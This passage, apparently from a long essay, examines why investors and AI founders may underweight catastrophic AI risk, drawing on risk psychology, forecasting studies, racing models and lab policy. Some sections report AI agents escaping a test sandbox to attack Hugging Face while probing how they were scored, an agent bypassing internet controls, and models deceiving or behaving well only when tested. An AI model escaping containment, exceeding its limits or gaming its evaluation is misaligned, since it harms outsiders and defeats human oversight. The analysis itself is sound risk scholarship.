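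The comparison is loose because the experimenters counted any probability up to 20% as rare, the 32 points were worth only 64 cents, and the students who read the odds had no reason to doubt them. An investor who thinks Hubinger's figure is a guess won't overweight it just because he has read it.

Venture investors can learn about rare successes from a description instead of relying on their own few deals, because firms such as Horsley Bridge have compiled figures on thousands of investments that any newcomer can read. Their pursuit of rare gains therefore also doesn't contradict the results from the students who learned by clicking, who neglected rare gains as well as rare losses. Nobody can compile such figures for AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

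### Floods, farms and seat belts

Households often don't protect themselves against rare disasters. In the 1970s the American government paid as much as 90% of the premium for flood insurance, and people still didn't buy it, according to *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978). The paper cites surveys and experiments by the economist Howard Kunreuther and others, which found that people would rather insure against small, likely losses than large, unlikely ones. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because families can't absorb large losses.

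One experiment put people in charge of an imaginary farm and offered them insurance against five hazards. Each policy cost $500 and covered an average loss of $495. When the hazard was a 25% chance of losing $1,980, 73% bought the policy. When it was a one-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose the farm, only 33% did. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people don't like to worry about improbable things, and that they think of insurance as an investment, so they want a policy that will probably pay something back. A lab's spending on protection against catastrophe has the same drawback, because if it works, the only result is that no catastrophe happens.

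They also noticed an exception in nuclear accidents, which many people feared even though they were just as rare. The psychologists thought this was because the public had no first-hand experience of nuclear plants running safely. People learned about the plants from news reports, which covered breakdowns and ignored ordinary days. Something similar could divide investors who see AI's routine results in company accounts from people who know it mainly from alarming news. We can't tell from this explanation which side has the odds right.

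The seat-belt study was about how the length of a period changes the way people see a risk. The psychologists estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million killed somebody in the car and one in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. Nearly every trip therefore ended safely and rewarded the driver for not bothering with the belt. But over 40,000 trips, or 800 a year for fifty years, an American's chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and of a disabling injury about 33%.

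The psychologists gave 41 people the odds for a single trip and 38 people the odds for a lifetime of driving. In the first group, 10% expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while in the second, 39% expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second. However, the lifetime group also read a statement that belts were important, and the single-trip group read one that they were unnecessary, so the odds may not explain the whole difference. Most of the participants were students, and nobody checked whether they wore their belts afterwards.

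The same arithmetic applies to any small risk that people run repeatedly. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, then over twenty years it is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 18%

A 1% annual chance of an AI catastrophe is about 0.25% over a single quarter, the period in which listed companies report results, and nearly 10% over the ten-year life of a typical venture fund. An investor who thinks in quarters may reasonably feel that the danger can wait. But restating the risk over a longer period, such as twenty years, does not make the 1% more reliable. Drivers can check their odds of an accident against national statistics, while the 1% is a guess about something that has never happened.

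Making the danger sound worse may not help either. According to a review of fifteen years of research on frightening messages, cited by Slovic and colleagues, a consequence may seem less likely the more terrible it is. People may believe that neglecting their teeth will cause cavities but not that it will blind them. Extinction may sound improbable partly because it is so extreme.

### Whether argument changes the estimate

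If experience misleads people about rare dangers, a good argument might correct them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an unusually thorough test of this idea. In the spring of 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe fairly likely this century and 11 who thought it very unlikely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in prediction contests. The worried group were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

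*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes a study in which sceptics and people worried about AI risk spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

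The two groups agreed about more than those figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI, such as a large fall in population, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how abruptly the harm would come. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

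The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views.

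More recently, Kestin and Soares (2026) found that argument can change views faster in a different audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The talk lasted about 13 minutes, and a longer conversation followed in which Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, assuming nobody restrained the AI companies, rose from about 51% to 57%.

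The change depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Soares co-wrote both the book, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the study, and he gave the talk himself. People who attend such an event are also hardly typical, and the attendees' average before the talk was three times that of the AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023.

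The two studies used different questions and very different participants, but together they suggest that an investor who has never thought about the subject may be easier to persuade than one who has already settled on a view. The newcomers at Harvard left after about an hour with higher estimates and much more confidence in them, but neither study shows that people became more accurate.

### The case that investors have it right

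The risk could still be tiny, and investors could be right to give it little weight. The best-known case for a similar view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI will change the world much as electricity did, over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and the 2% expressed what the astronomers had yet to measure, until more observations settled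 the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so no observation could settle it now.

They have reason to expect good news, because an AI system has to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored the traffic laws or robbed the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything that mattered. However, a system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm. The essay concedes that leading models have already shown some deception but treats it as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to catch it.

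On this view, markets also help because customers don't want systems that misbehave. Waymo had the most cautious reputation among four large self-driving car companies and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which were less careful, failed. If that pattern held across AI, investors could leave safety to the profit motive. But Narayanan and Kapoor also describe industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which profit made safety worse until regulators intervened, and they concede that a very large company with poor controls might bring down civilisation along with itself. That is close to the judgment-proof problem, and they treat it as a reason to prevent any one company from gaining so much power.

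Their objection to numerical estimates is the most relevant to investors. As the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) summarises it, insurers derive probabilities from thousands of past claims, but estimates of AI risk have no such basis. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) favours making society more resilient over restricting what companies release. Downes, a blogger who disagrees with them, says one of their complaints is that such restrictions respond to anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones.

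Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the fear of AI deciding to kill people is a category error, because software isn't alive and has no wishes. He also complained that the people who fear this can't say what evidence would prove them wrong. His firm invests heavily in AI, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

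All these objections rest on the principle that a claim with no track record deserves little weight, which has some support. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. One reader of the institute's earlier study argued that elaborate theories about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade proven forecasters probably isn't good enough.

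The same tournament shows where the principle fails. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI then made on four benchmarks. They gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The experts did better on the benchmarks, averaging 24.6%, but they were surprised too. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to their views of existential risk, so neither side's record settles the larger question. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts disaster will look accurate until one happens, so its success has the same weakness as the clean record.

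The argument about early tests also assumes that the risk isn't abrupt, so that dangerous behaviour shows up while the stakes are still low. But a system that behaves well only because it is being tested would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can catch such a system, but AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. It also denies that controlling AI systems is enough if their goals are wrong, and that advanced AI would spread slowly.

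*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends reporting both a lower and an upper probability, so that ignorance isn't treated as safety. If a die definitely has a star on one face and may have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. For AI catastrophe, the lower number might well be zero, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, but the upper one would still be too high to ignore.

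An investor who accepted both numbers would still have to choose one to plan around. In 2001 Yudkowsky compared two kinds of caution in planning a toll bridge. Someone forecasting its revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while someone designing its structure should assume ten times the expected traffic. Investors mostly practise the first kind of caution, which favours the unexciting prediction.

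If the sceptics are right that the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, critics can hardly accuse an investor of misjudging it. But the evidence wouldn't support a probability of zero either. When astronomers found that the asteroid YR4 might hit the Earth, they kept measuring until they knew whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want more money for research and better systems for monitoring risk, so an investor persuaded by them has a reason to pay for both.

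### What the escapes of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, an event that resembled the real demonstrations the sceptical forecasters had asked for. METR, the testing group from the forecasters' question, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them.

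The incident disproves the claim that AI agents stay where their developers put them. It also partly tests the argument about early failures. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the failure came early, before anyone had put such agents in charge of something vital. But it harmed an outside company, and it happened in an environment meant to contain the agents while their developers looked for problems.

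It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. There has still been no catastrophe, and the 45% ceiling hasn't changed. Breaking into a company during a hacking test also falls short of what the forecasters specified, which was an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. And the agents' behaviour is little evidence of how a superintelligence, which nobody has built, would behave.

How far somebody should change their estimate after such an incident depends on how much more likely the incident is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. If it is twice as likely, the median sceptic in the 2023 study should go from 0.12% to 0.24%, and the median worried participant from 20% to 33%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence and ended up further apart. Even if the incident were ten times as likely, the sceptic would only reach about 1.2%. It may in fact be about equally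 likely either way, because people who expect AI to turn out like other technologies also expected accidents.

The clearest effect so far has been on what people are willing to discuss. Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that news of the Hugging Face episode and other "rogue AI" episodes, and people's own use of agents, help explain why Coxon's resignation drew so much attention when warnings from more famous people had not. Anthropic's approaching share sale probably helped too.

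The escapes gave investors experience of part of a risk that had only been described to them before. The Technion students gave the most weight to their most recent experiences. If investors do the same, their concern should have peaked just after the break-in and should fade with each month without another incident.

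## Why the less worried tend to build first

Even if founders and investors are right about AI risk on average, the industry they create may be too reckless, because people who underestimate the danger are more likely to go ahead than people who overestimate it. Once several labs are competing, even the worried ones have a reason to take fewer precautions than they would like.

### Who starts a company

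*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become owners of small businesses, nearly half of them shops. Each owner was asked how many chances in ten the business had of succeeding. The average answer was 8.1. A third of the owners answered ten, and 81% answered at least seven. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

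The owners were less hopeful about other people's businesses, giving "any business like yours" an average of 5.9 chances in ten. 68% rated their own chances higher than those of a similar business, and only 5% rated them lower. Their confidence was also almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Nine facts about the owners and their firms, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in their answers.

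This doesn't prove that optimists are more likely to start businesses. The typical owner had already been in business for a year, and people often exaggerate the merits of a choice after making it. Cooper and colleagues thought this partly explained the owners' optimism. The survey also left out people who had considered starting a business and decided against it.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied the decision to enter a market in an experiment published in 1999. Players chose simultaneously whether to enter a market that had room for only some of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The entrants therefore made money as a group as long as they exceeded capacity by no more than four. More players entered in rounds where skill decided the ranking than in rounds where chance did. The effect was strongest among people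 who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, apparently because they forgot that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

Grieco and Hogarth dispute that overconfidence explains results like these. Based on their own experiment, they argue that people prefer uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent. On either account, the people who feel most capable enter. However, in later experiments, such as those of Moore and Cain (2007), too many players entered contests of skill when the task was easy and too few when it was hard. Building advanced AI is hard, so the finding of excess entry may not apply to it.

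These studies are also about commercial success, and a founder can be confident in his business while fearing his product. The closest parallel to AI risk is that founders rated their own chances of success at 8.1 out of 10 on average, but those of similar businesses at 5.9. A founder who thinks AI labs in general are dangerous may likewise think his own is an exception.

### The unilateralist's curse

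Too many firms can go ahead even if nobody is overconfident. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and where any one of them could take an action that affects them all. If each member acts on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should.

Imagine that five firms are considering a project whose true value to the world is −1. Each firm estimates the value with a random error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A firm goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, so its error has to be greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of n firms goes ahead is

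1 − (1 − 0.159)^n

| Firms that could go ahead alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If five firms each independently have an 84% chance of rejecting a harmful project, it is still more likely than not that at least one will go ahead. Any firm that does will be among those that most overestimated the project's value. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

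The same arithmetic applies to raising money. A founder who pitches to twenty venture funds may need only one of them to lead the investment. If each fund has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the project, he will almost certainly find one that does. The other nineteen may have judged the danger correctly, but their refusals don't stop the project.

The firms could nearly eliminate the problem by sharing their estimates. The project would go ahead only about 1% of the time if all five acted on the average of their estimates, and about 3% of the time if they took a majority vote. A firm that couldn't consult the others could instead require a higher estimate before proceeding. To bring the chance that anyone proceeds back down to 16%, each of the five would have to hold off unless its own estimate was above roughly 0.8.

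The 58% figure holds only if the firms err independently. Real labs hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their errors probably overlap. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16% again, and sharing estimates would not help. Deferring to the group can also do harm when most of its members are wrong. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour their advice to conform. The argument for the curse also assumes that every firm wants what is best for the world. A founder who mainly considers his own gains will go ahead even more readily.

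### A race in which everyone knows the odds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, none of which misjudges the danger. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could work if it took no precautions and ranges from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

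A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

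s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > Δ ÷ e

To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety level down to Δ ÷ e, its lead divided by enmity. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. If both had taken every precaution, the same team would have won and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. Both teams know this, but either would lose the race if it alone took every precaution.

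The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 0% | 50% |
| Two teams, capabilities known | 42% | 67% |
| Five teams, capabilities unknown | 60% | 80% |
| Five teams, capabilities known | 67% | 83% |

The model is more useful for showing how the risk changes than for forecasting it, because nobody knows how much safety work slows a team down or how much the labs mind losing to one another. The risk rises with enmity between teams. It also rises with the number of teams, since the top two are then usually closer together. It falls if the teams differ more in ability, and doubling the spread of capabilities reduces it as much as halving enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by AI companies to share extreme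 profits, which would make losing the race less painful and so reduce enmity.

*Racing to the precipice* reports the surprising finding that the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other. A team that knows a rival is just behind can tell that cutting safety could change the result, but a team that doesn't know how close the race is can't. This seems to count against publishing test scores and letting outsiders inspect the labs, though the model doesn't allow for an agreement to slow down, which labs would have trouble enforcing without information about one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

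### When fear of disaster stops mattering

A simpler example shows what happens to a lab that does fear disaster. Two equally able labs compete for a prize of $100 billion. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no danger. A lab that rushes while the other is careful wins for certain, but with a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, again with a 20% chance of disaster. (All the figures are invented.) One lab's average winnings, in billions of dollars, are:

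| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Lab rushes | 80 | 40 |

The lab and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 40 each, when they could have earned 50 each by not rushing.

Now suppose the founders care about the people a disaster would hurt, themselves included, as much as about losing another $200 billion. A 20% chance of disaster then counts as an extra loss of $40 billion. If the rival is careful, rushing is now worth 80 − 40 = 40, which is less than the 50 from being careful, so the founders prefer to be careful too. If the rival rushes, the 20% chance of disaster exists whatever the founders do. Rushing is then worth 40 − 40 = 0, and being careful is worth 0 − 40 = −40. Their concern lowers both values by the same amount, so they still prefer to rush.

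Founders like these would happily keep to an agreement that both labs be careful, but only if they trusted the other lab to keep to it, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Making them more afraid would not help, because even if they minded a disaster ten times as much, they would still rush if their rival did. They are powerless like Ruth, except that they would have a way out if the two labs could check on each other.

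Whether real labs are in the dilemma is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing isn't in anyone's interest, partly because the prize may be smaller than the racers think and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms may race for ever if the shared risk is low, but can't if it is high enough. So the choice between racing and restraint may depend partly on how dangerous the labs believe the technology is, which would give accurate estimates of the danger some value after all.

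*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's previous move. Their general willingness to take risks did not alone explain the results. However, the participants were not running companies, and their unsafe choices put no lives at risk.

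Selection and competition also reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects had no chance of winning. But if precautions slow development, the team least interested in them will finish ahead of equally able rivals.

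### Founders who expect disaster

Some founders are worried. Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs Anthropic, told *The Logan Bartlett Show* in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk told the Abundance Summit in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development a year earlier, and launched his own lab, xAI, within months of signing. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and he co-founded OpenAI that December.

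These were spoken remarks about different outcomes, and none specified a time frame, so they can't be compared closely. Altman may have been half joking. But Musk and Amodei gave figures at least as high as Hubinger's and about a hundred times the median sceptical forecaster's, so neither ignorance of the danger nor optimism about it explains why those two built AI companies.

Amodei explains it by denying that the odds are fixed. People sometimes talk as if building AI were a roll of "grim cosmic dice", writes Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when the risk really depends on what the builders do. On this view, a 25% chance of disaster is a reason to build more carefully. The argument that a careful lab should therefore join the race needs five things to be true:

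1. Others will build powerful AI if this lab doesn't.
2. Careful building makes the technology much safer.
3. This lab will be more careful than its rivals.
4. The lab has more influence for the better at the frontier than it would have elsewhere.
5. It will stay careful when that becomes expensive.

It is easy to believe in 2026 that others will build advanced AI, since several companies and two governments are trying. It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI because he trusted neither Google nor OpenAI. Each new lab was partly a response to earlier ones and gave later founders a reason to start their own. So every founder can be right that someone else will build it, even though founders together helped make that true.

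Amodei claims that good safeguards, careful training and close inspection of a model's workings can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, even the most careful lab could cause a catastrophe.

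We should expect founders to believe their own lab is the careful one whether or not it is, so their confidence can't settle the question. Most of the business owners in the 1985 survey also thought they would do better than similar firms. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has said that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely. Amodei called that claim an "outrageous lie". Anthropic has published more about its models' dangers than a company interested only in sales would, which is some evidence that it is careful.

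Amodei describes influencing other companies through a "race to the top". Thousands of people have applied to work at Anthropic, and he asks those who accept an offer because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. As thezvi points out, Amodei also concedes that the method works to some extent for a company in second place, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

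A rough calculation shows that a safer new lab can lower or raise the total risk, depending on how the other labs respond. Suppose the others have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and the new lab is half as likely to cause one and has a one-in-three chance of beating them. If the others don't change their behaviour, the newcomer reduces the total risk to about 17%. If its example improves their standards and lowers their own risk to 15%, the total falls to about 13%. But if the added competition makes them hurry and raises their risk above 25%, the new lab increases the total risk, even if it is as careful as its founders claimed. Nobody has measured whether its example or the added competition has the larger effect.

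A lab's record can show whether it stays careful under pressure. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But every large contract for computing power makes a delay more expensive, and the people who would have to reach that conclusion have spent years and staked fortunes on the belief that AI can be built safely.

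### The end of an unconditional promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities, included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company then rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is close to what the racing model predicts, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity and a lab with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic didn't go nearly that far, since its policy still requires safeguards and risk reports. In the two-lab example, a lab that stops while its rival rushes gives up its winnings without reducing the danger. Dropping the promise may therefore have been consistent with caring about the danger.

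But the promise had been a large part of the evidence that Anthropic was different. It was meant for when caution would put a lab at the greatest disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. A conditional promise also reassures rivals less. If every lab will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, at most one will ever pause, and none will in a close race.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

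Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The company had already asked labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case AI systems began building their own successors, but the proposal left critics unconvinced, according to Scientific American. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems across the industry were starting to build their successors and that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

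Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, which he expected to be harder. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said some of the coordination between labs would need the government's help, because competition law might forbid it. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

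A founder would propose this if he believed he was in the two-lab example and feared a disaster. A company that was ahead might also propose it to stay ahead. The evaluators matter because they could show each lab whether the others were keeping their word.

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed. Altman promised the same access for evaluators and said the labs needn't wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Holding them back would help against misuse by customers but would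 do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, which comes from what happens inside the labs.

Other people in the industry suspected a trick. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the large labs a cartel that wanted to dictate terms to everyone else. The investor David Sacks said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. The two-lab example is one answer to Sacks, because one lab's restraint achieves nothing if another carries on. His objection is stronger when only a few labs are competing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch up. If so, either could slow progress at the frontier considerably by agreeing terms with just one competitor.

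In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks, whereas an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fraction of an employee's pay will eventually apply for a job there. He also says that Anthropic is winning the race. If its lead is significant, the condition its February policy sets for a pause may already be met, though Anthropic decides whether it has been.

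On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because safety concerns made it "ill-advised", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. But his finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, so OpenAI may have given up little by waiting.

Governments were less receptive, and the replies fit the reasoning in the two-lab table. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

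### What the labs did next

Ten days after his essay, Amodei's company released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Reuters reported. Google announced its own, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access at first. Neither release broke a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean stopping training or technical progress. But outsiders can't tell from the releases whether anyone had slowed down, because they don't know when the models would otherwise have appeared.

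OpenAI showed more restraint. It paused training of its most capable models in late September, and Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The reasons were problems with its own systems. One of its agents had bypassed controls on internet access, and in internal tests Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits of its task. A lab that can't control its product has a commercial reason to hold it back, whatever its competitors do.

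On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own and delay one model's main training run by six weeks. These measures are more useful evidence than a statement of support, because people can estimate their effects.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delays for the AI Futures Project, using a model that he says is highly uncertain. If a lab kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of its research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other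 research would continue in the meantime, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic is therefore doing on its own roughly a quarter of what it wants the law to require of everyone. That is more than the two-lab example predicts for a company whose rivals are rushing. It is also far less than Lifland thinks necessary. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and wants the labs to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

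## Whether financial markets can price extinction

An investor accused of underweighting AI risk has a reply that doesn't depend on how the labs behave. If AI kills everyone, no portfolio pays out, so she can fully believe in the danger and still leave it out of her decisions. Step by step, the argument is:

1. An investor's job is to choose the investments that leave her and her clients best off.
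2. If humanity dies out, every investment is worth nothing to them.
3. Extinction therefore can't make one investment better than another.
4. Her choice doesn't change the chance of extinction.
5. So she can ignore that chance when she invests.

Finance theory supports the claim that extinction risk can't make one investment better than another, at least if both pay at the same time. An asset's price depends on what it will pay in each possible future, how likely that future is, and how much people in it will value an extra dollar. Nobody will be alive to value a dollar after extinction, so those futures add nothing to any price. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the futures in which people survive. Suppose one share will pay $200 in ten years and another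 $100, with a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect. Both are worth a tenth less than if survival were certain, so the first still costs twice as much as the second.

Ruth would have done better to turn down the frontier lab only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded two in three, and that threshold holds only if her money would be safe in the bank. Extinction would make a bank deposit as worthless as a stake in the lab, so even a 99% chance of extinction would not make the bank a better choice.

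However, the argument only compares investments with one another, and Ruth could also spend the money. She would enjoy a holiday this year whether or not humanity survives the decade, but her savings are useful only if it does, so a higher chance of extinction is a reason to save less. The claim that an investor's choice doesn't affect the odds of extinction is also far more likely to hold for somebody who buys a hundred shares in a listed company than for a fund that leads a young lab's first round of investment.

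### What a 10% chance does to a share price

Investors often value a company as a multiple of the cash it will produce next year. If the cash grows at a steady rate for ever, the multiple is

1 ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking risks. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, the multiple is 20.

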